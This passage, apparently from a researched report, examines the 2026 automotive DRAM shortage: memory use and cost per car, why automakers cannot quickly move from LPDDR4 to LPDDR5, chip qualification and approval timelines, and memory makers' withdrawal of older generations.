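| Typical | About 16 GB | Roughly $40 (estimated from Gasgoo's figures) |
| High-end | About 40 GB to over 100 GB | Over $150 |
| Level 4 (drives itself within set limits) | Over 300 GB | No figure |

Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S give the values for basic and high-end cars, and an average of about $24 for the A segment, the smallest class of car. At $2.50 to $2.80 per gigabyte, $10 would buy about 4 GB and $150 would buy 54 to 60 GB, which fits the quantities in the table.

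### Why the estimates differ

UBS's range of $25 to $150 and the estimate of less than $10 probably differ because they describe different cars. The lower estimate is for the simplest models, while $24 is an average for a class that also includes better-equipped small cars. UBS's lower limit is almost the same as that average, so UBS may have left out the cheapest models. S&P's "north of $150" has no upper limit, and the memory in a few cars with very large computers could cost far more.

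The estimates also depend on their date. S&P's values are for 2025, whereas UBS published its range in early 2026, when prices were already rising quickly. By June, Gasgoo was reporting memory costs of $90–$220 for cars that used to need $40–$90 worth. Two automakers can also pay different prices for the same chips in the same month if one has an older contract.

Other estimates differ because they include flash storage. TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Memory Vendor Share* (2026) puts sales of all automotive memory at about $8.1 billion in 2025, or about $84 for each of the 97 million cars that Micron expected the industry to sell that year. DRAM is only part of that, so an average of $100 or more per car for DRAM alone would be too high.

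### Where the figure of 278 GB comes from

On May 14, 2026, the trade publication EE Times gave a figure of 278 GB of memory per vehicle and linked it to EU safety rules. The number is several years old and comes instead from *Bits, bytes, and the connected car*, a report Micron commissioned from S&P Global Mobility. Micron repeated it in a blog post that is also the source of the 90 GB figure in The Drive's article.

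The post predicts that by 2026 the average vehicle "will use roughly 278GB of DRAM and NAND", a figure that includes storage as well as memory. The post is undated but refers to the end of 2023 as in the future. It attributes the growth to autonomy, connectivity and new ways of arranging a car's electronics, and doesn't mention EU rules. Micron's page for a commissioned S&P report, *Automotive innovation and its impact on memory and storage technologies*, lists similar causes.

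The forecast also fits poorly with the rest of the post, which gives about 90 GB for cars sold in 2025, so the amount would have to triple in a year. At 278 GB each, 97 million cars would need about 27 billion GB. But the post's 2026 totals are 7.2 billion GB for infotainment and 2.1 billion GB for driver assistance and control units, which add up to 9.3 billion GB, or about 96 GB per car. Those totals may leave out some systems, but those systems probably don't account for two thirds of all the memory in cars.

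Most of the 278 GB would be storage. TrendForce estimates that a Tesla has about 500 GB of flash, several times as much as its DRAM, with space for camera recordings and software updates. S&P Global notes that regulations, especially in Europe, require many driver-assistance features, so automakers cannot remove them to save memory.

### Which cars are most exposed

S&P Global ranks Tesla and Chinese electric-car start-ups among the most exposed automakers because they include large displays, AI features and automated driving as standard. When each car uses more memory, its cost rises more as memory prices rise, and more cars are affected if deliveries fall short. Counterpoint Research lists driving chips from XPeng and Li Auto that each come with 64 GB of memory in four 16 GB units, which is four times Micron's figure for the total in an average car.

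Tesla, Rivian and some Chinese automakers have moved many functions to a few central computers, which may leave them more exposed to the shortage. "Those guys can't build cars without DRAMs," Phil Amsrud of S&P Global told Noble, adding that traditional automakers might for once have a small advantage. An automaker may still be able to sell a car with separate units if it leaves out an optional display or assistance package, but it can't sell a car without its central computer. CarBuzz's *Unpopular Tech Trend May Wreak Havoc On Car Production* (2026) reports that UBS also saw more risk for Tesla and Rivian than for Ford and General Motors, which are larger and longer established. Ford and GM may lose this advantage, since both are developing cars with central computers.

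An electric motor has little to do with how much memory a car needs. S&P Global (2026) estimates that the chips in electric cars are worth two to two and a half times as much as those in combustion cars, but that estimate covers all chips, not just memory. Micron says in a white paper that electrification affects memory less directly than other trends do, and that electric cars need more memory because they usually have more driver assistance and better infotainment. A basic electric car could therefore be less exposed to the shortage than a luxury gasoline car.

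An automaker's risk depends on the generation of memory it uses as well as the quantity. S&P Global considers automakers that moved early to LPDDR5 less exposed, even if they use as much memory as others, because memory makers are investing in that generation. Chinese start-ups have widely adopted the faster LPDDR5X for their most advanced driving systems, according to Counterpoint. They face a large bill in 2026, but may be better placed in 2028 than a traditional automaker whose designs still need LPDDR4.

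S&P also expects that automakers would build fewer entry-level cars if memory became very scarce, because expensive cars earn more. This is less convincing for DRAM than for chips that every car needs in similar numbers, because what matters is the profit per gigabyte. Suppose a basic car uses 3 GB and earns $500, while a premium car uses 60 GB and earns $6,000. Building one fewer premium car would free enough memory for 20 basic cars, which together earn $10,000. In practice, the freed chips might not fit the basic cars, since Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S note that memory is hard to interchange between vehicle systems.

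### The car industry's share of DRAM sales

Cars account for about 3% of the DRAM market, according to a June 2026 Gasgoo article. UBS put their share at a low single-digit percentage of revenue, Noble reported in February.

| Buyers | Share of DRAM revenue | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | About 35% | UBS, reported February 2026 |
| Computers | 25% | UBS, reported February 2026 |
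| Servers and data centers | About 20% | UBS, reported February 2026 |
| Servers | 45% | Gartner, March 2026, forecast for 2026 |
| Cars | About 3% | Gasgoo, June 2026 |

Noble's article doesn't give the year for the UBS shares, and the one for servers looks out of date. *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a report for the research firm Gartner, gives the higher figure and also projects that servers will take 38% of DRAM measured in bits. Micron said in March that data centers would account for more than half of demand in 2026, but it was counting bits and appears to have combined DRAM with flash.

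The car industry's share of total memory sales had been growing from the 2.6% that Yole Group estimated for 2021. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecasts that total memory sales will rise 248% to $706 billion in 2026, which implies about $203 billion in 2025. The $8.1 billion for cars was therefore about 4% of the total. To keep that share in 2026, automakers and their suppliers would have to spend about $28 billion. If they spend less, their share of sales will fall even if they receive as many chips as before.

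Memory makers could supply the whole car industry with a few percent of their output, but they would lose little revenue if they failed to meet its demand.

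## Why cars cannot quickly switch to newer memory

Automakers can't quickly switch to newer memory when a supplier drops an older type. Engineers choose the processor for a car's systems years before the first car reaches a buyer, and the processor determines which memory those systems use. Gasgoo reported that LPDDR4 and its variant LPDDR4X were still the dominant memory in cars in June 2026, and that the cockpit and driving systems of the vast majority of "intelligent" models on sale depended on them.

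### What the processor accepts

Every SoC that uses DRAM contains a memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the DRAM and collects the data. To read data, the controller puts a command and an address on one set of wires, in time with a clock signal. The DRAM chip finds the data and sends it back in a burst on other wires, along with a strobe, a signal that marks when each bit is valid. This works only if both chips use the same voltages, wires and timing.

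DDR4 has separate pins for several kinds of command, while DDR5 sends them through 14 shared pins. A DDR4 chip normally returns eight bits on every data wire for each read, and a DDR5 chip returns sixteen. Micron's *DDR5 DRAM* calls DDR5 memory and DDR4 motherboards "physically and electrically incompatible".

| | DDR4 | DDR5 | LPDDR4 | LPDDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core voltage | 1.2 V | 1.1 V | 1.1 V | 1.05 or 0.9 V |
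| Voltage on the data wires | 1.2 V | 1.1 V | 1.1 V (LPDDR4X: 0.6 V) | 0.5 or 0.3 V |
| Top speed per data wire, in megabits per second | 3,200 | 8,800 | 4,267 | 6,400 |

No two generations of low-power memory (LPDDR) are compatible either, according to Sankaranarayanan (2020) in *Key Features Designers Should Know About LPDDR5*, an article for the chip design company Synopsys. In LPDDR4, the command clock runs as fast as the strobe, up to 2,133 MHz. Matching the strobe would have been too hard at LPDDR5 speeds, so the newer standard runs the command clock at a quarter of the strobe's frequency, or 800 MHz at 6,400 megabits per second. It also replaces the two-way strobe with separate signals for writing and reading. A software update can't make an old SoC support these changes, because the memory controller is part of the silicon.

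Some SoCs accept only one generation of memory. Texas Instruments (2022) describes a group of its TDA4 car processors as having a "dedicated interface to LPDDR4". Others are more flexible. NXP's compatibility guide *i.MX95/i.MX952* lists both LPDDR5 and LPDDR4X as suitable for the two processors it covers, but rules out chips that work only as LPDDR4 or only as LPDDR5X. Designers could in principle make every SoC this flexible, but Tom's Hardware notes that supporting different types of memory with one design has always been hard, and there was little reason to pay for the extra work when LPDDR4 was cheap and plentiful.

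LPDDR4 was also a normal choice until recently. In August 2024, SamMobile (2024) reported that Qualcomm had just approved Samsung's automotive LPDDR4X for its car platform. Samsung did not expect to have samples of its next automotive LPDDR5 until the fourth quarter of that year. Micron had the new generation earlier, but LPDDR4X was still a reasonable choice for a team that settled its design in 2022 or 2023.

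### The circuit board and the software

Even if the SoC accepts both generations, the circuit board usually has to change. At LPDDR4's top speed, each bit lasts less than a quarter of a nanosecond, and a signal travels roughly 3.5 centimeters along a board in that time. Small differences in the length or spacing of the wires can therefore corrupt the data. Texas Instruments (2023) tells customers that they need an excellent board to reach these speeds and that simulating it before production is essential. A board for LPDDR5 needs a new layout, new simulations, and a power supply that delivers different voltages.

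The software that starts the computer must also change. It configures the controller for how the memory is organized and runs "training", in which the controller sends test patterns and adjusts its timing until the data arrives correctly. Compared with DDR4, DDR5 adds training steps for the command wires.

Even replacing a memory chip with another of the same generation and capacity can require changes to the startup software. In an example from outside the car industry, TechNexion, which makes small computer modules, ran short of a 4 GB LPDDR4 chip from Micron in 2026 and replaced it with an equivalent from Kingston. The hardware around the chip stayed the same, but the new chip had a different internal arrangement. TechNexion's *Software Migration for products with LPDDR4 4GB Memory* lists changes to the startup software for four products, in versions going back to 2018. Customers have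 to install these changes before the new modules will work. An automaker that switches generations has to change its startup software too, and also replace the board and often the SoC.

### Testing the chip

Before a memory chip can go into a car, its manufacturer usually tests it to AEC-Q100. Renesas' *AEC-Q100 Qualification* describes this as a standard for packaged chips from the Automotive Electronics Council. All About Circuits lists its four temperature grades, which all start at −40°C. Grade 3 goes up to 85°C, grade 2 to 105°C, grade 1 to 125°C and grade 0 to 150°C.

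One of the longest tests is for operating life. Engineers run 231 chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C, as Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* explains. Heat speeds up the processes that wear out a chip, so a few weeks in an oven can stand in for years on the road. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

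*T*₁ is the temperature in use and *T*₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy that sets off the wear process. Monolithic's example is a chip that runs for 12,000 hours at an average of 87°C, which would be about two hours a day for 15 years. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, the acceleration is about 8.6. The 1,000 hours of testing then represent about 8,600 hours of driving, and a test representing all 12,000 hours would take about 1,400 hours, or eight weeks.

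In another test, engineers heat and cool grade 2 chips between −55°C and 125°C a thousand times, according to a table from ASM International. NASA, which has studied the standard for its own electronics, notes that several tests require chips from three production lots and that the goal is zero defects. Manufacturers can save time by reusing results from closely related chips.

All this takes months rather than years, and the memory maker does the work. It shouldn't delay an automaker that moves to an established product, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron already sell automotive-grade LPDDR5X, according to Counterpoint Research. It does slow new suppliers. In February, S&P Global Mobility (2026) wrote that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had no DRAM qualified to AEC-Q100 and was unlikely to contribute much to automotive supply before 2028.

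### Functional safety

While AEC-Q100 covers whether a chip survives, ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, covers what happens to people in and around the car if the chip fails. According to a Micron white paper, engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control the car. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

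Micron developed its automotive LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 to ASIL D, and SK Hynix's LPDDR5X has the same approval, according to The Component Club's *Why SK hynix LPDDR5X Achieving ASIL D Matters for Automotive Memory* (2026). So suitable chips exist, but a certificate for the memory doesn't cover the finished unit. Thundercomm's *SA8295P Automotive Development Platform* describes a Qualcomm cockpit module, with two LPDDR4X chips on it, as a "safety element out of context", meaning that Qualcomm developed it for an assumed use, here at ASIL B. Whoever builds the module into a car has to check that the assumptions hold.

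A new generation of memory requires revisiting that analysis, because the memory can fail in different ways and has different protections. For instance, Sankaranarayanan lists the correction of single-bit errors on the wires between memory and processor as a new feature of LPDDR5. The tier 1 supplier has to decide whether to rely on this correction, and then show that it works. ISO 26262 sets no fixed duration for this work, which should take less time for a navigation screen than for automatic braking.

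### Approval by the supplier's customers

The tier 1 supplier and often the automaker must then approve the part. The industry's standard procedure for this is the production part approval process (PPAP). *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024), a guideline from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, gives target times for approving changes to parts already in production. The working group behind the guideline included Bosch, Continental, Infineon and NXP.

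| What the change may affect | Customer's first responses | Evaluation | Closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the component | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| How the customer assembles it on a board | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| How the finished unit works | 6 weeks | Depends on the application | 2 weeks | 8 weeks plus evaluation |

These are targets, and the evaluation period only starts once the customer has any samples it needs. The targets also cover much smaller changes than a new memory generation, such as shrinking a chip's design or moving its production to another factory. A switch from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 affects the finished unit, so it belongs at least in the last row, for which ZVEI gives no total.

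In practice, suppliers can give more notice. ON Semiconductor gave customers 12 months' notice, unless they approved sooner, when it changed the dimensions of the metal frame inside the package of some automotive parts. Counterpoint reports that Micron began making DDR4 with a newer production process in Virginia in May 2026 and expects qualified output by the end of the year. That is about seven months, even though Micron's customers already use DDR4.

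Finally, the automaker tests the new unit in the vehicle with the cameras, screens and other computers it communicates with. The Investor writes that automakers can't easily swap in a new memory part without months of retesting. Winbond's *Planning for Memory Supply in Future Vehicle Platforms* likewise warns that using a replacement part requires qualifying it, checking the software and repeating the validation. Winbond sells memory and wants automakers to choose suppliers with long-term supply in mind, but the steps it lists match those in ZVEI's guideline.

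Zhang argues in *Rising Memory Chip Prices Hit the Car Industry* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Economic Observer, that supply cuts directly raise prices because long certification leaves automakers without a substitute. This fits the sharp rise in automotive LPDDR4 prices by January 2026, when the chips were still available.

### One model from design to spare parts

A computer maker that launches new laptops every year can change memory with the next one, but a car stays in production much longer. Chippong, an anonymous website about chip supply, puts the life of an infotainment platform at 8 to 12 years. This source is weak evidence for an exact figure, so the model below is only an illustration. It assumes three years of development, eight years of production and ten more years of spare parts.

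| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | The tier 1 supplier chooses an SoC that needs LPDDR4 |
| 2021–2023 | Board design, software, qualification and vehicle tests |
| Start of 2024 | Production of the car begins |
| **End of 2027** | **Automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 production ends, on S&P's estimate** |
| End of 2031 | Production of the car ends |
| End of 2041 | Spare-parts supply ends |

The memory becomes unavailable halfway through the car's production, though S&P's date is an estimate and the memory makers' own plans differ. If the automaker builds 100,000 of these cars a year, it needs memory for another 400,000 cars after 2027, plus spare parts for all 800,000. Spare parts will be needed longest, but the remaining years of production are the bigger problem because they require far more memory. If 2% of the 800,000 cars need a new cockpit computer after 2027, that adds 16,000 sets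 of chips, only about 4% of the total.

The automaker could buy all the chips in advance. Chipmakers normally accept final orders when they discontinue a product. NXP follows an industry standard and allows deliveries for up to 12 months after the discontinuation takes effect. On such terms, the automaker would have about a year to take delivery of four years' supply, and it would pay very high prices and compete with everyone else doing the same. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S think stockpiles can delay the shortage but not resolve it.

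Whether an automaker should stockpile older chips or redesign a car to use newer memory depends largely on how much longer the car will be produced. If a redesign costs $20 million and the automaker builds 100,000 of the cars a year, the redesign adds $200 per car when one year of production remains and $50 when four years remain. It therefore makes sense to stockpile chips for models that are about to end and redesign those that will continue into the 2030s.

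### Are two years enough?

In December 2025 Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S forecast that all of the top 10 cockpit designs of 2028, and 8 of the top 10 ADAS designs, would use DDR4 or LPDDR4. Most cars then planned for production in 2028 had such designs. The forecast assumed that the industry would keep to its plans, and they published it to persuade companies to change those plans. They wrote that the industry had two years to move to LPDDR5, and that this was enough time if processor makers, tier 1 suppliers and automakers all acted quickly.

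A supplier could plausibly switch a single design within two years if a suitable processor already exists. ZVEI allows 20 weeks for a board-level change, which would leave about 19 months to design the board, adapt the software, analyze safety and test the car. Some of these steps can overlap. The switch is much easier if the SoC accepts both generations of memory. If the old SoC accepts only LPDDR4, the supplier needs a new one, preferably from the same family so that it can keep most of its software. Thundercomm's *SA8255P and SA8775P Ride SX 4.0 Automotive Development Platform* describes a development kit that uses LPDDR5, so Qualcomm's customers have such an option. If no similar processor is available, the supplier would have to start almost from scratch, and two years looks very short.

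Many car models can share one design, so redesigning the 18 leading systems in the forecast could cover a lot of vehicles. Each model would still need its own tests.

It is more doubtful that the whole industry can do this at once, because the same few processor makers and tier 1 suppliers have to redesign many systems while also developing new ones. A supplier with ten affected products can't put its best engineers on all of them. S&P's later publications are less optimistic than the December forecast. In February S&P Global expected "redesign pressure" to last from 2028 to 2031, which is hard to reconcile with most companies finishing by the end of 2027. In May it found that new programs were moving to LPDDR5 but older cockpit and ADAS systems were not, or not far enough.

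By December 2026, one of the two years had passed. A company that started promptly could still meet the deadline with an existing SoC family, but one that starts now and needs a new processor probably can't. That company will depend on stockpiles or on a memory maker that produces the old generation for longer than S&P assumed.

### Why early adopters have an easier time

Automakers that moved early to LPDDR5 benefit from memory makers' investment in that generation, and the step from LPDDR5 to LPDDR5X is much smaller than the one from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5. Micron's automotive LPDDR5X can also run at LPDDR5 speed, and Qualcomm has qualified it for use at that speed, according to an announcement that I-Connect007 reprinted. Samsung says its newest automotive LPDDR5X keeps the same "form, fit, and function" as its earlier LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X products.

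An automaker with an LPDDR5 design can therefore often adopt the newer chip without changing the SoC or the board. It still has to test and approve the part, which takes months according to ZVEI's timetable. NXP also warns customers to check the full data sheet, because its processors can't use chips that work only as LPDDR5X.

Many early adopters chose LPDDR5 because they needed its speed for automated driving, not necessarily because they foresaw the shortage. S&P Global traces their advantage to platform and processor choices made years earlier. An automaker can have this advantage in one system but not another, with LPDDR5 in its driving computer and LPDDR4X in its cockpit. S&P Global expects future investment to go to LPDDR6 as well as LPDDR5. If the next generation is as incompatible as the previous ones, cars designed around LPDDR5 today will face the same problem when memory makers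 move on.

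## How memory makers are withdrawing the older generations

Memory makers seldom end a whole generation at once. They discontinue particular versions of a chip, and may stop selling a chip to one group of customers while still supplying another. In January 2025, Micron notified computer and data center companies that it was discontinuing two DDR4 chip designs. Kolbl (2025) then assured Micron's "embedded" customers, who build chips into other equipment, that the notice did not apply to them, in *End of Life of DRAM DDR4 Compute Segment (Z41C, Z42B)*. She listed more than 40 products they could still order and wrote that her unit had no plans to discontinue them, but would decide according to market conditions.

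News that a company is "ending DDR4" therefore doesn't tell an automaker whether it can still buy the version in its cars.

### From the notice to the last shipment

A memory maker begins a withdrawal by publishing a notice with the affected part numbers and the deadlines for final orders and final deliveries. Micron's *End of Life for LPDDR4 Z41M 8Gb SDP 200b x32 Non-Automotive Packages* (2025) is a simple example. Micron's *End of Life of Select NAND and LPDDR4 DRAM Components* (2026) covers a longer list that includes chips for cars.

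| Step | Non-automotive LPDDR4 | Selected flash and LPDDR4, including automotive grades |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | September 30, 2025 | February 2, 2026 |
| Orders become binding | December 30, 2025 | May 4, 2026 |
| Last orders | March 30, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Last shipments | September 30, 2026 | February 2, 2027 |

Once orders are binding, a customer can't cancel, reschedule or return anything Micron hasn't yet shipped. Under an industry standard that Micron cites, a customer who doesn't acknowledge the notice within 30 days has accepted it. Micron suggests replacements for most of the non-automotive chips, but warns they may not fit without changes. It suggests none for the LPDDR4 chips in the February notice and refers customers to their sales representative.

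Of the 20 standalone LPDDR4 chips in the February notice, 14 have Micron's codes for automotive temperature grades. Three of these belong to product families in Micron's data sheet *Automotive LPDDR4X/LPDDR4 SDRAM*. The notice covers particular revisions rather than whole families, so Micron may continue to sell closely related chips, but a supplier that uses one of the listed revisions still has to act.

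Micron's longevity program covers some of its products. Micron promises to keep a compatible product available for at least ten years and, if it discontinues a part, gives customers two years to convert, twice as long as in the notices above. The ten years start when Micron introduces the chip, so if a supplier chooses a four-year-old chip and the car enters production three years later, only three years of the guarantee remain.

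### Stockpiling or redesigning

A tier 1 supplier that receives a notice like the one in February has six months to place its final order. It can buy enough chips for the rest of the product's life, or just enough to last until a redesign is ready.

A lifetime order requires a forecast of car sales years ahead. Suppose a supplier orders memory for 300,000 cockpit computers, at $40 of memory per computer, for a total of $12 million. If it sells 20% fewer computers than planned, it has $2.4 million worth of chips that it can't return. If automakers want 20% more, it lacks memory for 60,000 computers and may have to pay for a redesign anyway. While memory is scarce, the supplier could probably resell a surplus, so ordering too little is the bigger risk, which encourages panic buying.

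Many buyers also had little in reserve. In May 2026, SemiMedia relayed reports that automotive and industrial buyers' DDR4 stocks had fallen from more than 31 weeks of supply to between six and eight weeks. A company with so little stock has to secure enough chips for current production before it can set any aside for 2028.

In *STM32MP1 & STM32MP2 DRAM Recommendations (Supply Chain Crisis)* (2026), an engineer on a forum run by the chipmaker STMicroelectronics describes designing a circuit board around Micron's LPDDR3, the generation before LPDDR4. The engineer had been advised that the memory would be available until at least 2029, but learned when ordering prototypes in March 2026 that final orders were due by August 31. The engineer could change the board to use another old type of memory, which might also be discontinued, or move to a newer processor that uses DDR4 or LPDDR4, which Samsung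 and SK Hynix are withdrawing. This is one anonymous account of a small product, but a car supplier that relies on informal assurances runs the same risk.

### Why a maker drops DDR4 while its price is rising

Gizchina's *DDR4 Prices Are Jumping 50% This Quarter* (2026) reports that DDR4 prices were likely to rise by more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, although analysts had predicted a rise of 10–20%. One would expect makers to respond by producing more DDR4.

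But the withdrawal is one cause of the high price. Samsung announced in April 2025 that it planned to end DDR4, and SK Hynix soon gave notice that it would end its own production by the second quarter of 2026, according to Han and Chen in *SK Hynix to end DDR4 production by 2Q26, sparks supply crunch*. By July, an 8 GB DDR4 module for PCs cost more than a DDR5 module of the same size. SK Hynix told investors that month that buyers were worried about supply and that the surge in demand would be short. If it believes this, it has little reason to plan its factories around the higher price.

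Analysts cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Delay Phase-out to 2026* (2025) also expected the price reversal to be brief, because a similar one between DDR2 and DDR3 had lasted about four months. But in November 2026, 16 months later, DDR4 cost over 40% more per gigabyte than DDR5 on the spot market.

Even at that price, DDR4 may not be the best use of a wafer. At the November spot prices per gigabyte, a wafer of DDR5 brings in more revenue than a wafer of DDR4 if it holds at least 42% more gigabytes. Newer production processes make smaller memory cells, so a DDR5 wafer made on a recent process could plausibly hold over 42% more than a DDR4 wafer made on an old one. Spot prices also exaggerate what a large maker could earn from DDR4, since the price would fall if Samsung suddenly offered much more of it.

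Makers also have to consider what they will sell in five years. Samsung's contracts with data center operators run for at least five years, include advance payments, and will take 60% to 70% of its future capacity, TechSpot reported in July 2026. Automakers that are moving to LPDDR5 can hardly promise to buy LPDDR4 until 2031. Once a maker converts a factory to a newer process, it can't quickly change back. According to TrendForce's *Out with the Old* (2026), SK Hynix had by January moved about 90% of its plant in Wuxi, China, to a newer process. The plant handles 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month and had been one of the company's main sources of older memory.

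High prices have delayed the withdrawal, however. In September 2025, TrendForce cited Korean reports that Samsung and SK Hynix would both keep making DDR4 through 2026, and that SK Hynix was temporarily making more of it in Wuxi. Fan and Wang's *Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly delay DDR4 phase-out* notes that neither company would comment. Samsung slowed its withdrawal further in the last quarter of 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to delay its planned DDR4 end-of-life* reports that Samsung reserved this supply for server customers who signed non-cancellable contracts. Automakers would not have benefited directly.

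In mid-2026, *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages* (Roach and Alcorn, 2026) described PC companies returning to DDR4. This is weak evidence that more chips are coming, because many companies that sell memory modules buy the chips from someone else. PC companies that return to DDR4 also compete with other buyers for the remaining chips.

### Where the three makers stand

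Samsung's position is the hardest to establish because the dates for its automotive memory come from third parties. By April 2026 it had stopped accepting new orders for LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X and would fill existing orders through the end of the year, according to TechNave's *Samsung to end LPDDR4 and LPDDR4X production as transition to LPDDR5 begins*. In early May, SamMobile (2026) found that Samsung's website listed both as discontinued.

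Counterpoint Research reported in August that the April cutoff applies only to memory for mobile devices, and that automotive and industrial versions will continue until the first quarter of 2027, and perhaps longer. Samsung's Taiwan office told Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers, that Samsung had not officially discontinued DDR4 for industrial customers, though its current roadmap ran only to the end of 2026. Advantech still advised its teams to avoid Samsung's DDR4 in new products.

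In June 2025, Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, confirmed that the company had sent end-of-life notices for DDR4 and LPDDR4 to PC and data center customers but would keep supplying both to long-term customers in the automotive, industrial and networking industries (TrendForce, 2025).

| Maker | Products | Position | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | DDR4 for PCs and servers | Production extended through 2026 | September 2025, TrendForce |
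| Samsung | LPDDR4 for phones | No new orders; production through 2026 | April 2026, TechNave |
| Samsung | Automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 | Until the first quarter of 2027, possibly longer | August 2026, Counterpoint |
| SK Hynix | DDR4 in general | Production extended through 2026 | September 2025, TrendForce |
| SK Hynix | Automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 | No public commitment beyond 2026 | August 2026, Counterpoint |
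| Micron | DDR4 and LPDDR4 for PCs and data centers | Production winding down after the first quarter of 2026 | June 2025, TrendForce |
| Micron | Automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 | Continuing and expanding | August 2026, Counterpoint |
| Micron | Selected automotive LPDDR4 versions | Last shipments in February 2027 | February 2026, Micron |

Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix appears to have announced a new date for cars since August. The news since then points toward newer products. In September, TrendForce's *SK hynix 1c DRAM Reportedly to Overtake 1b as Main Process* (2026) reported that SK Hynix was rapidly expanding its most advanced process, which it needs for its next HBM, and would make more DRAM with it than with any other process by early 2027.

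SK Hynix first planned to stop making DDR4 by mid-2026, then postponed the date by about half a year. Samsung could also extend automotive production again, and a few percent of its output would help considerably in such a small industry. But Samsung hasn't promised an extension, so automakers can't plan cars around one.

### Micron's expansion in Virginia

Micron is the only one of the three that has publicly committed to making DDR4 and LPDDR4 for the long term. It is spending more than $2 billion on its factory in Manassas, Virginia, which supplies automotive, defense, industrial, networking and medical customers. Micron's *Virginia expansion advances memory made in the USA* lists $275 million in federal funding and up to $70 million from the state, if the company meets targets for investment and jobs.

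On May 22, 2026, Micron (2026) celebrated the start of production on 1α (1-alpha), its most advanced process for DDR4. It expects "qualified" output, meaning chips that have passed its tests, by the end of the year. Customers must then approve the chips for their own products, so they are unlikely to reach cars in large numbers before 2027.

Micron promised to quadruple its DDR4 wafer supply in Manassas, but gave no starting figure. News reports often say that Micron will quadruple its DDR4 production, but the promise doesn't cover its other factories. For example, if Manassas now processes 10 DDR4 wafers for every 40 that Micron processes elsewhere, and it goes up to 40 while the other factories stop, Micron's total would fall from 50 to 40. However, each 1α wafer should hold more memory than one made on an older process, so the number of gigabytes from Manassas could more than quadruple.

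It is also unclear how much of the new output will be LPDDR4, the type most cockpit and driving computers depend on. Processors that accept only LPDDR4 can't use DDR4 instead. Micron says the process suits both types, but the fourfold increase refers only to DDR4. In the company's June investor update, Sanjay Mehrotra also mentioned only the start of DDR4 production (Micron, 2026).

Micron says the factory currently makes about 2% of the world's memory chips. Cars account for a few percent of memory sales, so a factory of this size could matter to automakers, although it also makes flash and has many other customers.

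Micron's commitment is more credible because its automotive business has become much more profitable, so it no longer has to sacrifice much profit to serve automotive customers. In the quarter it reported in March 2026, its automotive and embedded unit had a gross margin of 68%, below the 74% to 79% of its other units. Three months later the unit's margin was 79%, up from 26% a year earlier (Micron, 2026). The unit also sells newer memory and flash, so these figures don't measure the margin on LPDDR4 alone.

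### S&P's two phases

In December 2025, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S of S&P predicted that automakers could get the older memory through 2027 by matching what other industries would pay, but that it would be unavailable at any price from 2028. The 2028 date is S&P's estimate of when automotive production of DDR4 and LPDDR4 will end.

The first phase has gone broadly as S&P predicted. S&P Global wrote in May 2026 that memory was still available to buyers who accepted higher prices, and called this a planning crisis rather than "a volume crisis". Micron's results cast some doubt on S&P's claim that automakers who pay enough will get all the volume they need. Revenue at Micron's automotive and embedded unit rose 57% in the quarter reported in March, while the amount of memory the unit shipped fell. These figures include industrial customers, however, and don't show whether any customer got less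 memory than it needed.

Micron's commitment should make the second phase considerably less severe. If the Virginia factory works as planned, DDR4 and probably LPDDR4 will still be in production in 2028, and some automakers will be able to buy them. Micron's supply agreements with automotive customers generally last three years, so those signed in 2026 should run into 2029, though Micron hasn't disclosed how much older memory they include. S&P's phrase about supply drying up at any price is therefore too strong for the industry as a whole.

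A severe shortage in 2028 is still quite possible. *Memory Chip Rivals Target Automotive Industry Growth* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, puts Samsung's share of automotive memory at 40%. The three makers together have 88%, so if Samsung's share of DRAM is similar, Micron and SK Hynix have about 48% between them. Even if all of that were Micron's, it would have to increase its automotive output by more than 80% to replace Samsung's. The real increase would be larger, because SK Hynix's customers would also need a new source.

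Automakers will need less older memory as they move to LPDDR5, so Micron wouldn't have to replace all the supply that other makers withdraw. How much it has to replace depends on how quickly automakers redesign their systems. Micron would also be the only large supplier of older memory left, so it could charge higher prices.

Older memory will most likely remain available from 2028, but in limited amounts and mainly to companies with contracts. An automaker whose supplier already uses Micron's chips and has an agreement could probably continue building an older design. One that relies on Samsung would first have to test and approve Micron's version, which is far less work than moving to LPDDR5, and could then buy it only if Micron had some left to sell. S&P's forecast could still prove accurate for an automaker that starts looking in late 2027.

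## How this shortage differs from the pandemic chip shortage

The chip shortage that began in late 2020 made automakers around the world stop assembly lines, which gave the warnings of February 2026 much of their force. But that shortage had different causes and involved different chips, so it only partly shows what a lack of DRAM would do.

### From cancelled orders to stopped assembly lines

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed car factories, and automakers sharply cut their chip orders because they expected to sell far fewer cars. People working and studying at home were buying more electronics, and chip factories gave the freed capacity to electronics makers. Demand for cars then came back early, partly because people wanted to avoid public transportation, according to Good Morning America's *Why the global chip shortage threatens the economy*.

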